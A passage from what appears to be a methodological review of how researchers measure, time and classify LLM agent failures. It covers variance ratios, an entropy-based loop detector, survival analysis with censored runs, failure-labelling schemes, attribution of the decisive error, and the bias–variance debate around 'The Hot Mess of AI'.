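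Another of its measures divides the variance of success on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The four strongest models had ratios of about 2.4 to 2.6, which Khanal and colleagues call a sign of capability. But most of the increase in variance follows from the drop in average success. A pass/fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. A model that drops from 94% to 83%, as MiniMax M2.5 did, must therefore show more variance. Those two averages alone give a ratio of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

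### A meltdown detector that misses loops

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops acting coherently. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates the entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The detector flags a run when H rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

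| Last five calls | Calls per tool | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same command five times | 5 | 0 | No |
| Edit, test, edit, test, edit | 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| Read, read, edit, edit, test | 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| List files, read, edit, test, read | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

No combination falls between 1.52 and 1.92, so an agent crosses the threshold exactly when it uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent working normally could cross it by listing the files, reading one, editing it, running the tests and reading the file again.

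A loop that uses only one tool scores zero, because that tool's share is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the action for more than 30 steps until the run ended. The detector would never have flagged this loop. It would also have missed the agent in the ten-file example, which kept editing and testing. The rule in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), which flags any action that an agent repeats five times in a row, would have caught the cloth loop.

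The detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on very long tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these two models earned the most partial credit on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies and sometimes spiral, calling the same tool with small changes. But repeated calls to one tool would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that stronger models use more kinds of tool. The harness also ended any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, which removed most exact loops before they could be counted.

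### When the budget ends a run

When a run stops at a 50-step limit, researchers don't know what the agent would have done at step 60. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle incomplete observations like this, which are called censored. It counts a censored run as evidence that the agent kept going for 50 steps, and leaves the run out of the calculation for later steps.

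Agent runs can also end in several ways, and each ending rules out the others. An agent that stops early at step 10 can't hand in a wrong result at step 30. Statisticians call these endings competing risks. The table shows ten invented runs, two with a budget of 50 steps and eight with a budget of 100.

| Run | Last step | Ending | Runs still going just before | Share of runs this ending stands for |
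|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Early stop | 10 | 10% |
| B | 20 | Correct result | 9 | 10% |
| C | 30 | Wrong hand-in | 8 | 10% |
| D | 40 | Early stop | 7 | 10% |
| E | 50 | Cut off at 50 | 6 | – |
| F | 50 | Cut off at 50 | 6 | – |
| G | 60 | Correct result | 4 | 15% |
| H | 70 | Wrong hand-in | 3 | 15% |
| I | 80 | Early stop | 2 | 15% |
| J | 100 | Cut off at 100 | 1 | 15% |

After step 50, 60% of the runs had not ended on their own, but only four were still under observation. Each of the four therefore represents 15% of all runs. Adding up the last column gives the estimated share of each ending under a 100-step budget.

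| Ending | Simple count | With censoring | Each ending analysed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 30% | 35% | 61% |
| Wrong hand-in | 20% | 25% | 42% |
| Correct result | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| Timeout | 30% | 15% | – |

The last column shows the result of a common mistake, which is to calculate a Kaplan–Meier estimate (the standard survival curve) for each ending separately and treat the other endings as censored. This assumes that an agent that has already submitted its work could still stop early. The three figures add up to 136%, so they can't be shares of the same runs.

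Whether a timeout counts as a failure or a censored run depends on the research question. If the deadline is part of the task, a timeout is one of the ways a run can end. With a 50-step deadline for all ten runs, 60% would time out and 20% would stop early. With a 100-step deadline, an estimated 15% would time out and 35% would stop early, even though the agents behave the same way.

The method also assumes that the censored runs would have continued like the others. That is reasonable if researchers assign the step limits in advance, but less so for a limit on tokens or cost, which cuts off the wordiest runs first. Lost runs can cause a similar bias. In a trial for *Beyond pass@1*, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%.

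*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is the largest application of survival curves to agents, with 84,540 trajectories. It adapts the children's marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and end the run, or keep waiting to receive two points at the end. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 runs, which is 16.6% of the total, although the paper gives 17.6%.

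Bogdanov and colleagues also sorted the agents' stated reasons for giving in. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 43% mentioned impulse or craving. Among those that gave in during the last six, 16% did, and the most common reason was weighing costs against benefits. Telling the model to act as a child or an older person greatly changed the reasons, so they may reflect role-play more than what makes agents stop working.

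The task is too artificial to give failure rates for real work. The agents had nothing to do except wait, there was only one way to fail, and no run was cut short before step 20. The eight models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. The study is mainly useful for showing how to measure when agents stop.

### What counts as one failure

To plot survival curves, researchers label how each run ended, but to explain the endings they also have to label the causes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known scheme for this. It has 14 failure modes, such as repeating steps, losing the conversation history and stopping prematurely. Annotators read a whole run and mark each mode as present or absent, so one run can have several.

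Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people each mark a failure mode in 10% of runs at random, they will agree on 82% of runs, mostly because both leave it unmarked. If they instead agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Three annotators initially had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.24. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions over several rounds, using 15 runs in total, and raised it to 0.88. People who had not helped revise the definitions might agree less. OpenAI's o1 model, used as a judge, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

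*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, sorts failures by the ability the agent lacked instead of by its behaviour. Its three categories are planning and acting, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome. The study analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four tests. This classification suits developers who want to know what to train, but it requires an extra inference, because two people who see the same repeated command may disagree about whether the agent planned badly or failed to notice the result.

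Other schemes differ in what they label. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) labels each failed run with its earliest dominant cause. *Aegis* (2025) labels the first subtask the agent failed and ignores errors the agent corrected. *TRAIL* (2025) counts every error, for a total of 841 in 148 runs. HORIZON has its own list of seven causes, and ChainWorld assigns a single main cause from another list.

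The looping agent in the ten-file example shows how much this matters. Its wrong diagnosis came first, and dozens of useless edits followed.

| Scheme | What gets a label | Likely result for the looping agent |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | The whole run, with any of 14 modes | Repeated steps, and perhaps a failure to recognise when to stop |
| *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs* | The run's earliest dominant cause | The wrong diagnosis |
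| *Aegis* | The first failed subtask | The repair of file seven |
| *TRAIL* | Every error | A long list of errors |

Percentages from these schemes also have different denominators. If 20 of 100 failed runs contain a loop and annotators assign 250 labels, loops occur in 20% of failures but make up 8% of labels. The percentages that Cemri and colleagues publish for their 14 modes are shares of labels, because they add up to 100% even though a run can have several modes.

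Some failed runs can't be classified. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four tests, and could not assess 147 of them from the records, including 87 from a single test. Leaving out such cases would make the remaining labels look more representative than they are.

### Isolated and cascading failures

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used MAST to label 310 runs from ITBench, in which agents investigate outages in business software. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

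Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated. It often found the right signals but ended the run without checking its conclusion. They describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as cascading, with a small mismatch between reasoning and action leading the agent away from its instructions and then off the task. GPT-OSS-120B also lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, which never happened with Gemini. If their account is right, requiring a check before the agent can finish would help Gemini most, while GPT-OSS-120B would need earlier error detection and better memory.

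The counts show that several problems occurred in the same run, but not which came first or whether one caused another, so they don't establish a cascade. A weak model could make five unrelated mistakes in one run. Gemini's typical failure also had more than one problem, with an average of 2.6.

Repetition alone was a poor sign of failure. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, because an agent has to query a system several times to see whether it has stabilised. The article is less clear about how it classifies incorrect verification, which it calls the strongest predictor of failure but later lists among the recoverable problems.

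*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for groups of models that debate a question. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% still contained an error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, while failures to recover appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a debate that goes wrong and ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. Even so, the comparison shows that we can't tell which errors matter by listing only those from failed runs.

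*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examines the order of errors in 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this comes from hard tasks, where all steps are more error-prone, but such a large ratio is hard to explain by task difficulty alone. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes and mostly followed from earlier errors in reasoning or planning.

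### Finding the decisive error

A developer repairing an agent wants to know which mistake caused a failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) gives a formal test, which replaces one action with a perfect one, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the task now succeeds. The decisive error is the earliest action whose replacement makes the task succeed.

The test is hard to carry out because someone has to know the perfect action and restore the environment to its state at that step. The agent may also act differently on a rerun and succeed by luck, so each step needs several reruns. Checking every step of a 50-step run five times would take 250 partial runs.

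Some failed runs have no single decisive error. If an agent types the wrong value in file seven and also forgets file nine, correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves a failed run. Because agents fix many early mistakes, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) checks whether the agent later fixed an error and whether that error contributed to the final failure. Merely retrying the same request doesn't count as a fix.

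Most studies identify only the first mistake, which people can usually find. *Locating Hidden Failures* counted an action as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Two annotators agreed on where the mistake occurred with a kappa of 0.73.

Models did much worse. The best of six judges, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. These runs averaged around 30 steps, so guessing a step at random would succeed only about 3% to 4% of the time. The judges' accuracy fell as runs got longer. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher.

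A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on the human labels, located mistakes better than all six judges. When it chose the best of several runs, success on command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The larger models seem to have done worse more because they lacked training on this task than because they lacked general ability.

Classifying mistakes is even harder. Two Gemini models labelled mistakes that people had already located, using 88 detailed categories grouped into 10 families. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the detailed category. Precise percentages for narrow failure types are therefore not very reliable when they are based on a single model's labels.

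### Do longer runs fail less consistently?

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent makes the same error each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. In software repairs, where each test either passes or fails, it is the chance that a failed test, chosen at random from all the runs, would pass in another run of the same task.

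The three invented agents from the pass^k table fail equally often but score differently. The agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 60%, and the one with success rates of 90% and 30% scores 37.5%. The agent that always succeeds on some tasks and never on others scores zero, because retrying a task it has failed never helps.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median had less consistent errors than shorter runs, but similar scores.

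This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency. An agent may take many steps because something unusual has already gone wrong, and unusual problems lead to varied results. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, but an agent that has changed a database usually can't average several versions of its actions.

The paper concludes more broadly that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure provides no evidence about this, because it counts a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors vary, and a broken model as coherent if it always gives the same answer. The post does not dispute the result on length, but it argues that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more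 so in most of the experiments, and that none of the experiments justify predictions about superintelligent systems.

In a reply, the paper's side accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, distinguishing it from how similar errors are within a single run. The distinction matters for agents because a random slip can differ from run to run, while within each run the agent builds consistently on whichever slip it made. Errors can therefore compound within each run even when they are less consistent across runs.

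### What a failure rate has to include

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that turning a count of failures into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work. For example, 20 loops in 1,000 runs is one loop per 500 steps if each run has 10 steps, but one per 5,000 if each has 100.

The limits on a run determine how long the agent can continue, and so how much opportunity it has to fail. A study therefore has to report every limit and the number of runs that reached it. *Beyond pass@1* gives its step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, which makes its results on the longest tasks hard to compare with those of other studies.

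Studies need to describe the harness in the same detail. When a model replied without calling a tool, Khanal and colleagues' software reminded it up to three times to continue, while *AGIBenchmark* ended the run at the first such reply. The same agent would show more early stops in *AGIBenchmark*. Khanal and colleagues also found that a harness with a notepad lowered partial credit on longer tasks for six of ten models and did not clearly help any.

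Studies should record one ending for every run, including runs that succeeded and runs lost to technical faults. They should count causes separately, but *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) mixes the two by listing "premature termination" and "step loop" alongside missing information.

Reports should state how many times the agent attempted each task and the temperature setting, which controls how random its output is. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, while Khanal and colleagues set it to 0.7, so their agents would have differed in consistency even if both studies had used the same models.

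When a study classifies failures by cause, readers need to know who assigned the labels, whether a run could have more than one, how well the annotators agreed and how many runs they could not classify. A small analysis can still be useful if it reports these details. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) classifies only 11 failures and states that one author labeled them without fixed rules or a second reader, so its result is a hypothesis.

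Recovery rates also depend on the denominator. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from an error, while in *Locating Hidden Failures* agents recovered in only 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. These figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of successful runs and the second is a share of runs with mistakes.

A short report could give readers all the information they need to calculate reliability and failure rates. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks three times each, with a named harness and a limit of 200 steps. Of the 300 runs, 150 succeed, 60 submit a wrong result, 45 stop early, 40 reach the step limit and 5 end in server errors. The agent solves 35 tasks all three times. Pass@1 is therefore 50% and pass^3 is 35%. Early stops make up 15% of all runs, or 31% of failures excluding server errors.
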